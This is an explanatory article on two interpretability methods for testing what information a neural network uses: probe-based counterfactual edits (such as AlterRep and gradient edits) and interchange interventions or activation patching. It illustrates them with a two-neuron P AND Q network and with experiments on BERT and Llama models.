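# Probe-based counterfactuals and interchange interventions: two ways to test what a neural network uses

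## What the two methods do, and a small network to test them on

Probe-based counterfactuals and interchange interventions are two methods for testing whether a neural network uses a given piece of information. Both change the network's internal state partway through a computation and measure the effect on the output. In a probe-based counterfactual, the researcher edits the state so that it encodes a chosen value of some property, such as "plural". In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the researcher overwrites all or part of the state with values that the network computed on a different input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most work on them concerns language models.

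### Hidden states, directions and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list for every token at every layer. The list for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. A hidden state has 768 numbers in BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from Google, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B.

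A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction, written v, is an arrow of length one in that space. The projection of a hidden state h onto v is the weighted sum v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, which measures how far h extends along v. Adding a multiple of v to h changes this projection without changing the projection onto any direction perpendicular to v. A subspace is the set of points one can reach by adding multiples of a few directions, so two directions span a plane. Projecting h onto a subspace keeps the part of h that lies in the subspace and drops the rest.

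A single neuron is also a direction, one that runs along a coordinate axis, so *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching individual neurons as a special case of patching a subspace. The general case matters because a property need not line up with any neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation on this total singles out the neuron axes, so a property can lie along any direction. Some properties may have no single direction, and the same survey collects several counterexamples to the idea that they all do.

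To look for a property, researchers usually train a probe. They run the network on many labelled inputs, store the hidden states, and fit a separate classifier or regression that predicts the label from the stored numbers. The network itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and g turns the resulting number into a prediction. The weights w point along the probe direction. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable.

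### Why a good probe is not enough

If a probe predicts a property well, the hidden state contains information about that property, but later layers may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the procedure, which trains the network and the probe in two separate steps and leaves the network's own task out of the second.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested probes on a property that they could be fairly sure was of no use to the network. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every sentence had a singular subject. Since subject number never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it with 76 to 80% accuracy, depending on the network, where guessing gives 50%. They did only slightly better, at 77 to 82%, on networks trained on an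 equally large ordinary sample. Much of the information probably came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a further comparison, probes scored 67 to 70% on networks that started from random word vectors and 72 to 77% on networks that started from pretrained ones.

The gap persists in larger networks. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for gender in Pythia-6.9B, a language model that had to continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun. A linear probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token position they tried, but an intervention trained to swap the pronoun succeeded at far fewer places.

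Even at a place that matters, a probe may find the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for people's birth years to the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. The probe fitted their data more closely than either of the two other directions they compared. But when they replaced the hidden state's value along the probe direction with another person's, the model's answers were as far from that person's decade as with no change. Making the same replacement along either of the other two directions roughly halved the error, so that layer did have a usable direction for birth year that the probe had not found.

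The gap can also be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a second network to break the model's hidden states into thousands of component features. When they removed 16 features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to, 13% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had some effect, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

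If a linear probe performs poorly, the property may be absent from the hidden state, or the hidden state may encode it in a form that the probe cannot extract.

### The two methods on one sentence

Both methods address this problem by changing the hidden state and observing the output. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network encodes the subject's number and uses it to predict the verb. In the sentence "The skater that the officers love is happy", with "is" hidden, the network has to match the verb to "skater" rather than to the closer noun "officers" in order to prefer "is" to "are".

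In a probe-based counterfactual, the researcher trains a probe to predict from hidden states whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher then runs the network on the skater sentence, shifts the hidden state along the probe direction until the probe predicts "plural", and runs the remaining layers on the edited state. If the network now favours "are", the edit changed something the network uses.

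In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs a second sentence (the source input), "The skaters that the officers love are happy", and stores its hidden state at some layer and position. The researcher then runs the original sentence (the base input) and replaces all or part of its hidden state with the stored values. If the network switches to "are", the copied values carried something that the choice of verb depends on.

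The example comes from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021). The paper's probe-based method, AlterRep, edits a different property of the same sentence: whether the verb is inside the clause "that the officers love".

The word "counterfactual" has a loose sense and a strict one. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues use it loosely, for an altered version of something that is "similar to the original element in all aspects except one", and they offer their edit as an approximation to that ideal. "Probe-based counterfactual" uses the word in this loose sense. In the stricter sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a counterfactual is what would have happened on a particular past occasion if one thing had been different and the chance factors had stayed the same. A language model picks its words partly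 at random, so a strict counterfactual about a sentence it wrote has to keep the same random draws. In a later paper, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues criticize the literature for using such causal terms "casually and at times imprecisely".

### A network that computes P AND Q

Real hidden states are too large to follow by hand, so it helps to have a network with only two neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use one to introduce distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part of a hidden state to copy. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its neurons are

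h1 = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h2 = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

and its output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, which counts as "true" when it is positive. Since cos 20° is about 0.940 and sin 20° about 0.342, collecting the terms in p and q gives

output = (0.940 + 0.342)p + (0.940 − 0.342)q − 1.8 = 1.282p + 0.598q − 1.8

| p | q | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
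| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The network gets all four cases right, though the last only narrowly. It also weights p more than twice as heavily as q, even though AND treats its two inputs alike.

Both neurons mix p and q. When p is 1, h1 is 0.94 or 0.60 depending on q, and when p is 0, h1 is 0 or −0.34. A probe that uses only h1 would not reveal this mixing. It would predict p perfectly, because the rule "p is 1 whenever h1 exceeds 0.3" is correct in all four cases, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network stores p in h1. Overwriting h1 to change p would then also change part of q.

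Geiger and colleagues use a causal model to define what it means for the network to store p and q separately. A causal model is a small, explicit algorithm that serves as a hypothesis about what the network computes. Theirs has one variable for p, another for q, and a third that is true when both p and q are true. The hypothesis holds to the extent that changing some part of the network has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. The example network is easier to analyze than real ones because it is entirely linear, whereas real networks apply nonlinear functions to their activations between layers.

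### Which part to change, and what to write there

In every intervention of this kind, the researcher has to choose which part of the state to change and, separately, what value to write there.

When the P AND Q network receives the input p = 0, q = 1, h1 is −0.34, h2 is 0.94 and the answer is "false". Geiger and colleagues set h1 to 1.34, which changes the output to 1.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.48 and flips the answer to "true". Setting h2 to 1.34 instead gives −0.34 + 1.34 − 1.8 = −0.80, which is still "false". Setting h1 to 0 and leaving h2 at 0.94 gives −0.86, also "false", so a researcher who had tried only this change might have concluded that h1 does not matter. The network never produces the h1 value that flipped the answer by itself, because h1 does not rise above 0.94 on any of the four inputs.

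Software for these experiments also separates the two decisions. In Wu and colleagues' pyvene library, the user specifies the layer, the component, the token position and, if needed, the individual dimensions, and supplies the values as a separate argument. One of their examples runs the language model GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" and sets three dimensions at one token to zero. Another sets the same three dimensions to values from a run on "The capital of Italy is".

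The methods differ in how they settle each question:

| Method | Part of the state that changes | Value written there |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-based counterfactual | The probe direction, or a subspace from several probes | One the researcher chooses, so that the probe predicts the desired property |
| Whole-state patching | The entire hidden state at one site | The source run's value |
| Copying along a probe direction | The probe direction | The source run's value |
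| DAS | A subspace learned from the outcomes of interventions | The source run's value |

Copying an activation from another input has the advantage that the network actually produced the copied value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage to their layers, compares such copies with other replacement values, including zero and the average activation. Zero is the easiest to implement but typically lies outside the network's normal range of states. Even with a copied value, if the rest of the hidden state still comes from the base input, the combination may be one that no input would produce.

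The test in the third row of the table combines the two methods by copying a real value along the probe direction. Barez and colleagues describe it as a way to test whether a probe has found something the network uses, and Emneby and colleagues used it to test their birth-year probe. If a probe-based edit fails to move the output, the probe direction may be wrong, or the direction may be right and the researcher may have pushed the state too far or not far enough along it. Copying a real value along the same direction removes the need to guess how far to push. In the birth-year experiment, the values came from real people and the answers still did not move towards them, which suggests that the direction was wrong.

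## Setting a property to a chosen value through a probe

To set a property by hand, a researcher needs a direction to move along and a number to write there. Let w be the probe's weights, rescaled so that w has length one, and let c be the chosen value. The edited state is

h' = h + (c − w·h)w

The term in brackets is the difference between c and the current projection, and the edit moves the state along w by that amount. Because w·w = 1, the new projection is w·h + (c − w·h) = c.

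Training the probe determines w and a boundary, the projection at which the probe's prediction switches from one value to the other. It does not determine c. Any c on the correct side of the boundary gives the desired prediction, but the later layers may respond quite differently to a small change in the projection than to a large one.

### How far to push

The P AND Q network from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice of c can matter. Its hidden state is p times (0.940, 0.342) plus q times (−0.342, 0.940). These directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so projecting the state onto the first gives p, and projecting it onto the second gives q. A max-margin probe for p puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Trained on all four inputs, the probe finds the first direction, with its boundary at 0.5.

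Writing the value c for p changes the output to 1.282c + 0.598q − 1.8. If the edit sets p to true, the answer should be "false" when q is 0 and "true" when q is 1.

| Value written for p | Output from (0,0), should be "false" | Output from (0,1), should be "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.03, false | −0.43, false |
| 1.0 | −0.52, false | +0.08, true |
| 1.5 | +0.12, true | +0.72, true |
| 2.5 | +1.40, true | +2.00, true |

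The probe predicts "p is true" in every row, but the network gets both answers right only in the second. At 0.6 the push is too weak to change either answer. At 1.5 the extra p makes up for the missing q, and the network wrongly answers "true". Only values between about 0.94 and 1.40 work for both inputs, and this range can't be inferred from the probe's boundary. It is safer to use the average projection of real states that have the desired value. In this network, that average is 1.

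### AlterRep: reflecting the state across the boundary

AlterRep, from Ravfogel and colleagues, computes the new value from the state itself. It reflects the state across the probe's boundary and then moves it farther from that boundary. It also edits several directions at once, because a linear classifier can often predict the same property from more than one direction.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions. The researcher trains a linear classifier for the property and keeps its direction, w₁, then removes the component along w₁ from every hidden state and trains a second classifier on what is left. This gives a second direction, w₂, perpendicular to w₁. After m rounds there are m mutually perpendicular directions. Later directions are more weakly linked to the property, so m should be large enough to capture the property but small enough to limit unrelated information.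 In BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, 768 rounds would cover the whole space.

The directions split each hidden state into two parts:

h = h_N + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_m w_m, where aᵢ = wᵢ·h

The terms with the a's lie in the feature subspace, which the classifiers use to predict the property, and the remainder, h_N, is the part they cannot use. AlterRep leaves h_N unchanged and replaces each coordinate aᵢ with +α|aᵢ| to make the classifiers predict positive, or with −α|aᵢ| to make them predict negative, where α sets the strength of the intervention. Since the directions are perpendicular, changing one coordinate does not affect the others. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all m classifiers give the desired prediction afterwards.

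With α = 1, a coordinate of −0.5 becomes +0.5. With α = 4, it becomes +2.0, and a coordinate that already had the right sign also grows, from +0.5 to +2.0. The distance a coordinate moves depends on its starting value, so with α = 4 a coordinate of −0.01 moves only to +0.04.

AlterRep's rule puts the boundary at zero, so to apply it to the P AND Q network we first subtract 0.5 from p. A false p is then at −0.5, and an edit with α = 1 moves it to +0.5, the normal value for a true p. With α = 4, the edit moves it to +2.0, or 2.5 on the original scale, and the network answers "true" whatever q is. AlterRep guarantees that the edit satisfies all the classifiers, so satisfying them is no evidence that the strength is right. The toy network has an unusually narrow margin, so this example doesn't show that α = 4 is too large for a language model.

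There is also some doubt about the directions INLP finds. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, studied a related technique that deletes a property from the state and observes the output. They found that two alternatives to INLP, mean projection and LEACE, removed information in a more targeted way. Their result concerns deletion, but AlterRep also uses the directions INLP finds.

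### Following the probe's gradient

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, use a method that also works with nonlinear probes, which have no single direction. They keep the probe fixed, start from the network's own hidden state, and compute how a slight change to each number in the state would affect the probe's error relative to the desired value. They adjust the state to reduce the error, and repeat until 5,000 steps in a row bring no improvement. The procedure resembles an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. Tucker and colleagues point out that their use differs because their test sentences are ambiguous and they only push the state from one legitimate reading to another. The method is more flexible than AlterRep but gives less control. AlterRep has one strength setting with a plain geometric meaning, whereas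 a gradient search can end at any state that satisfies the probe.

### The relative-clause experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep in 2021 on BERT models, which are small by current standards. They edited whether a word is represented as being inside a relative clause, such as "that the officers love" in the skater sentence. If BERT uses the clause boundary to match the verb to "skater", editing the verb's hidden state to encode that the verb is inside the clause should make it agree with "officers" instead.

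A probe for clause membership could easily learn to detect grammatical number as well, and an edit based on it would then change the verb for the wrong reason. To prevent this, the researchers trained their classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs, which in English mostly have the same form in the singular and the plural. They also made sure the same words appeared inside a clause in some sentences and outside one in others. They used eight directions and α = 4, and edited one layer at a time.

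From the rules of English grammar they derived three predictions:

- Where the two nouns differ in number, an "inside" edit should make errors more likely and an "outside" edit should make them less likely.
- Where the nouns have the same number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither edit should matter.
- If BERT represents clause boundaries in a general way, directions learned from one type of relative clause should work on other types.

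They measured error as the wrong verb's share of the total probability that BERT gave to "is" and "are". In BERT-base, the average error was 8% before any edit. The "inside" edit had its largest effect in layer 7, where it raised the error by 14 percentage points. The "outside" edit lowered the error by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. There was little room for improvement, however, since in most sentences the state already encoded "outside" correctly. On the sentences where BERT initially preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

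The control sentences showed no significant change. Directions learned from one type of clause also worked on others, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT's representation is partly shared between types. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size produced very small changes that matched none of the predictions. These results are good evidence that BERT-base uses clause boundaries when it chooses the verb. An edit that merely damaged the hidden state would probably have caused errors in the control sentences too, and such errors began to appear when the researchers raised α to 6 and 8. The researchers suggest such large values may push the state too far from those the network normally produces.

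The effect appeared only in the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12), even though the probe was more than 90% accurate in every layer. BERT-large showed a similar pattern in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In BERT-tiny, which has two layers, no edit had the predicted effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues caution against concluding that the other layers of BERT-base hold the information without using it. Their classifiers are linear, while the layers that process the edited state are nonlinear and may transform it in ways that a linear analysis does not capture. So although a positive result supports a causal claim, a negative result may only mean that a different kind of edit was needed.

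Tucker and colleagues' experiments show how easily that can happen. They used a larger BERT and sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog were falling", with "were" hidden. "Was" fits if only the dog is falling, and "were" fits if both are. One kind of probe predicted each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, and another predicted the distance between pairs of words in that tree. Both kinds were accurate, but their edits had different effects. Edits through the distance probes shifted BERT's verb predictions in the expected direction, most consistently with a three-layer nonlinear probe, while edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect. A researcher with only the depth probe could have concluded that BERT ignores sentence structure.

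The same researchers also edited a BERT model further trained to answer questions. All their probes were accurate, but none produced consistent effects. They take this as a sign that the model may not use the structure, though they acknowledge that it is not proof.

### When the training examples mix two properties

The precaution with past-tense verbs addressed a problem that high probe accuracy can hide. Suppose someone trains a max-margin probe for p in the P AND Q network using only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). Because p and q always agree in these examples, the training data can't distinguish them, and the probe's direction ends up halfway between the directions for p and q, at 45 degrees to each. The probe is still 100% accurate on the training data and on any test data in which p and q agree. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) would reveal the problem because both fall exactly on the probe's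 boundary, but the data contain neither.

The researcher takes the state for (0,0) and sets "P true" by writing the value that (1,1) has along the probe direction, which is about 1.41. This moves the state to that of (1,1), so it changes q as well as p. The output is +0.08, or "true", but the correct answer for a true p and a false q is "false". The same edit also fails from (0,1). It produces a state with p = 0.5 and q = 1.5, and the output is −0.26, or "false", when the correct answer is "true".

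The problem is worse when the network does not use p at all. Suppose a network has the same hidden state, but its output depends only on q. Setting "P true" from (0,0) would also flip its answer, and the researcher would attribute to p an effect that comes entirely from q.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of this problem. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) used Wikipedia sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In the test set, that noun was plural in about 14% of sentences with a singular subject and about 29% of those with a plural one. A probe for the subject's number can therefore gain a little accuracy by also reading the other noun's number, and an edit through that probe will change both.

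### Checking that the edit changed one thing

Canby and colleagues propose checking edits with validation probes, which are not used to make the edit. They train these probes on separate sentences, selected so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers are independent. One validation probe reads the property that the edit should change (in the keys example, the number of "boy"), and another reads a property that it should leave unchanged (the number of "keys").

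Completeness measures whether the target property changed as intended. For a property with two values, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value after the edit. Selectivity measures whether the other property stayed put:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the validation probe's prediction) / (largest change possible)

If the probe gave "keys" a 90% chance of being plural before the edit and 50% after, the change is 0.4 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.56. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either score is low. Making no edit is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero because its completeness is close to zero.

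None of the methods tested scored well on both completeness and selectivity across all layers of BERT. Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. In the last layer, AlterRep did best, with α = 0.1. That setting changes a coordinate of −0.5 to +0.05, one-fortieth of the value it would have under the setting used in the relative-clause experiment, though that experiment involved a different property and layer. Methods that delete the property instead of setting it left much of it readable.

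Gradient edits through nonlinear probes ranked highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep ranked highest in layers 10 to 12. In their summary of the version published in 2025, Canby and colleagues make a stronger claim for nonlinear edits, calling them "almost always more reliable".

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to test HDMI, an editing method that needs no probe. HDMI uses the language model's own scores for possible next words. To change a subject from singular to plural, it adjusts the hidden state so that the score for "are" rises relative to that for "is". The table compares HDMI with earlier methods on sentences from the same Wikipedia collection. The BERT rows come from Canby and colleagues and the Llama rows from Khorasani and colleagues, all for the last layer.

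| Model | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Gradient edit, one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Deletion with INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient edit, one step | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient edit, many steps | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

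HDMI has the best balance on Llama, and it held up better than AlterRep on the much smaller Pythia-70M, where HDMI scored 0.89 and AlterRep 0.49. But it cannot replace a probe-based test of what the model uses. In the last layer, the score for each word is a linear function of the hidden state, so moving the state in the right direction, as HDMI is designed to do, will favour "are" over "is" in any model, whether or not that model represents the subject's number. The experiment establishes only the weaker finding that when a state is pushed towards a plural verb, a separate probe also classifies it as plural.

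### Does the check only measure decodability again?

Validation probes, like other probes, can detect information that the network doesn't use, which is the limitation that led researchers to interventions. An edit could score 1.00 for completeness by changing the property along directions that the validation probe reads but the network ignores, and the version of the property that the network uses might be unchanged. This objection applies most strongly to Khorasani and colleagues' comparison, because they evaluate the edited states "only with validation probes" and not by the text the model then generates.

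Canby and colleagues present the check as a prerequisite for claims about the model, and the objection is much weaker if the check is used only for that. Researchers first use the validation probes to test the edit, then use the model's output to test whether the property matters. If the output stays the same after an edit with low completeness, the experiment shows very little, because the property may never have changed. An unchanged output after an edit with high completeness gives at least some reason to think that the model does not use the property in that form.

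A second probe can also catch real mistakes if its training data are better than the first one's. In the P AND Q network, a validation probe for q trained on all four inputs would read 0 before the faulty "P true" edit from (0,0) and 1 after it. Selectivity would be close to zero, and the researcher would know that the edit had changed q, even though the validation probe measures only decodability.

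There is some evidence that the scores track effects on output. In BERT's last layer, more complete and more reliable edits generally changed more of the model's verb choices, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of them at most of the strengths tested. But BERT picked the right verb in 98.6% of these sentences before any edit, so it almost certainly relies on the subject's number, and an edit that truly changes the number should change the verb. The correlation gives no guidance for the harder case of a property that the model may not use.

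Tests on the output itself do not have this weakness. Ravfogel and colleagues' control sentences, for example, check selectivity through the model's behaviour and need no second probe. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard to networks that simulate how an environment develops over time. An edit must produce the intended course of events over the following steps, not just change what one can read from the state immediately afterwards. The result must also differ from what happens after no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

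Selectivity also covers only the properties that someone thought to check, which in the BERT experiments was just the number of the other noun. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see this as a particular problem for gradient edits, which come with few guarantees about what else they change. If the output changes after an edit, the cause may be the target property or damage to something that nobody measured. They add that if edits to two different properties change the model's behaviour in the same way, the edits alone cannot show which property the model was relying on.

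## Copying activations from a run on another input

A probe-based edit leaves the researcher to choose the value c, whereas an interchange intervention takes it from another run of the same network. Let h_b be the hidden state on the base input, h_s the hidden state at the same site on the source input, and v the direction to copy. The new state is

h' = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

which is the probe-based edit with c = v·h_s. Copying several perpendicular directions adds one such term for each. To copy a single neuron, v runs along that neuron's axis. To copy the entire state, h' is simply h_s, and no direction is needed.

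### The procedure and its score

As in the skater example, the researcher runs the network on the source input, copies part of its state into the run on the base input, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then makes the matching change in the causal model by running it on the base input with the matching variable set to the value it has on the source input. The researcher checks whether the network and the causal model give the same answer.

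*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this comparison with a network that adds three numbers. The paper's causal model first computes x + y and then adds z. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the causal model adds 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the base, which gives 12. If the network stores x + y at the chosen site, copying the source activations there should change its answer from 6 to 12. An answer of 15 would suggest that the copied activations also carried z, and an answer of 6 would suggest that the copy had no effect. Comparing the answer with the exact prediction is more informative than checking whether it changed, because 12 and 15 both differ from 6.

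In symbols, let N(b; H←s) be the network's answer on base b when part H has its value from source s, and let C(b; V←s) be the causal model's answer when variable V has its value from s. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with N(b; H←s) = C(b; V←s)) / (number of pairs tested)

The pairs are ordered, because copying from s into b is a different test from copying from b into s. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the score in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and defined it over all ordered pairs, though researchers usually have to use a random sample. If the base and source are the same input, the copy changes nothing, so IIA on those pairs equals ordinary accuracy. A network can answer every input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. The 2021 paper gives an example that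 computes AND perfectly but has an IIA of 81.25%, because 6 of its 32 swaps (16 for each of two variables) produce the wrong answer.

### Where the method came from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes the operation from a branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome, and applies it to gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it has for "man". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method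 for verb agreement, replacing a singular subject with a plural one or the reverse. Both papers measure how far the model's preference moves, without an explicit algorithm to predict the new answer.

The prediction came from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "elms" and "trees". Their algorithm works out which word is more general and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". For any two examples, it predicts whether a swap should reverse BERT's answer. The researchers made about 7 million swaps at one location, one for every pair of examples, and looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest group had 98 members.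 If swaps affected the answer at random, a group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely, but 98 examples were still a small part of the dataset. IIA later replaced this search for perfect groups with a single percentage.

Researchers have since applied the method beyond language. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copies representations from a "donor" run into a "recipient" run of a model that controls a robot, and measures how far the robot's planned path shifts. Both runs use the same random noise, so a difference in noise cannot cause the shift.

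### Why copy a value instead of choosing one

A neuron could hold any number, but real inputs produce only some of them. No input produces the 1.34 that Geiger and colleagues wrote into h1, for example, so it is unclear whether that value means "p is true".

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count an internal value as representing a value of the causal model's variable only if some input produces it. The internal value then represents whatever value the variable has on that input. The causal model can therefore predict the effect of a copied value. A value chosen by hand may represent nothing under this definition, in which case there is no prediction to test. The definition also rules out any site where two inputs produce the same internal value but the causal model gives the variable different values.

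This advantage applies only to the copied part. The combination of that part with the rest of the base state may still be new to the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, with one state at its rightmost point, (r, 0), and another at its top, (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the rightmost state into the top state gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. The paper extends the argument to almost every shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because swapping coordinates between two points in such a box always gives another point inside it.

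Researchers can at least check how far a patched state has moved. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for Google's language model Gemma 3, in a study of how models arrive at the confidence they state in their answers. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means the same direction), and their lengths stayed within about 10%. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the edited states are realistic, because a state can be close to the original overall and still contain a combination of features that never occurs in normal runs. The study's control is more persuasive, because edits at the next token position moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence. Displacement alone therefore does not explain the result.

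### Copying one neuron in the P AND Q network

In the P AND Q network, h1 alone predicts p perfectly, so it is natural to ask whether h1 holds p. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. The causal model takes p = 1 from the source and keeps q = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". In the network, the copy raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The output is

0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26

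which is "false". Neuron h1 does not hold p in the sense that the causal model requires.

Projecting the patched state, which no input produces, onto the directions for p and q shows why. The projection gives p = 0.88 and q = 0.68. The copy moved p most of the way from 0 to 1, but it also lowered q from 1 because h1 contains some of both.

This failure is easy to miss because h1 disagrees with the causal model on only one of the 16 ordered pairs, for an IIA of about 94%. The table shows how many predictions are correct when a researcher copies various parts of the state, assuming that each holds p. Its columns use different sets of pairs.

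| Part copied as "p" | All 16 pairs | The 4 pairs whose predicted answer changes | The 4 pairs that differ only in p | The 2 pairs made from (0,0) and (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron h1 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The entire state | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The direction for q | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The direction for p | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Copying nothing gets 12 of the 16 pairs right, or 75%, because most swaps of p should leave the answer to an AND unchanged. An IIA of 75% would therefore be no evidence that the network stores p. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the causal model predicts a different answer after the swap, and they required at least one such pair in every group of examples they counted as a success. In this network, copying nothing gets none of the four impactful pairs right, and copying h1 gets three.

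### Copying does not remove confounding

The probe trained only on (0,0) and (1,1) could not separate p from q, and the last column of the table shows the same problem for copying. Copying p from (1,1) into (0,0) should give p = 1 and q = 0, and copying q should give p = 0 and q = 1. The causal model predicts "false" in both cases. It also predicts "false" when either p or q is copied from (0,0) into (1,1). Results on these pairs therefore can't distinguish a part that holds p from one that holds q, and the direction for q gets a perfect score when tested as the direction for p.

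Without a causal model, the researcher can more easily misinterpret the result. Copying the entire state from (1,1) into (0,0) flips the answer to "true". Someone who was only looking for a change could attribute it to p, although the copy also changed q. The network produced the copied values on a real input, but that does not show which difference between the two inputs caused the effect.

Choosing better pairs solves this, and two kinds are useful. Pairs that differ only in p show whether the copied part carries p. They cannot show whether it also carries q, because q is the same in both runs, so copying the entire state gives the right answer for all four of these pairs. Pairs that also differ in q can reveal the extra content. When the entire state is copied from the run on (1,0) into the run on (0,1), the network outputs "false", but copying a part that held only p would leave q = 1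 in place and make the output "true".

The same reasoning applies to the skater sentence. Copying from a source that begins "The skaters that the officers love" tests whether the copied part carries the subject's number. A source that begins "The skater that the officer loves" has the same subject number but a different second noun, so if the copied part carries only the subject's number, the verb should not change. If it does change, the copied part contains other information.

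### Writing the pairs

Most researchers generate such pairs from templates, which let them control every word. Finlayson and colleagues sampled 300 prompts for each sentence structure. They avoided ordinary text because some nouns and verbs often occur together, which could influence the model's choice of verb. Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples.

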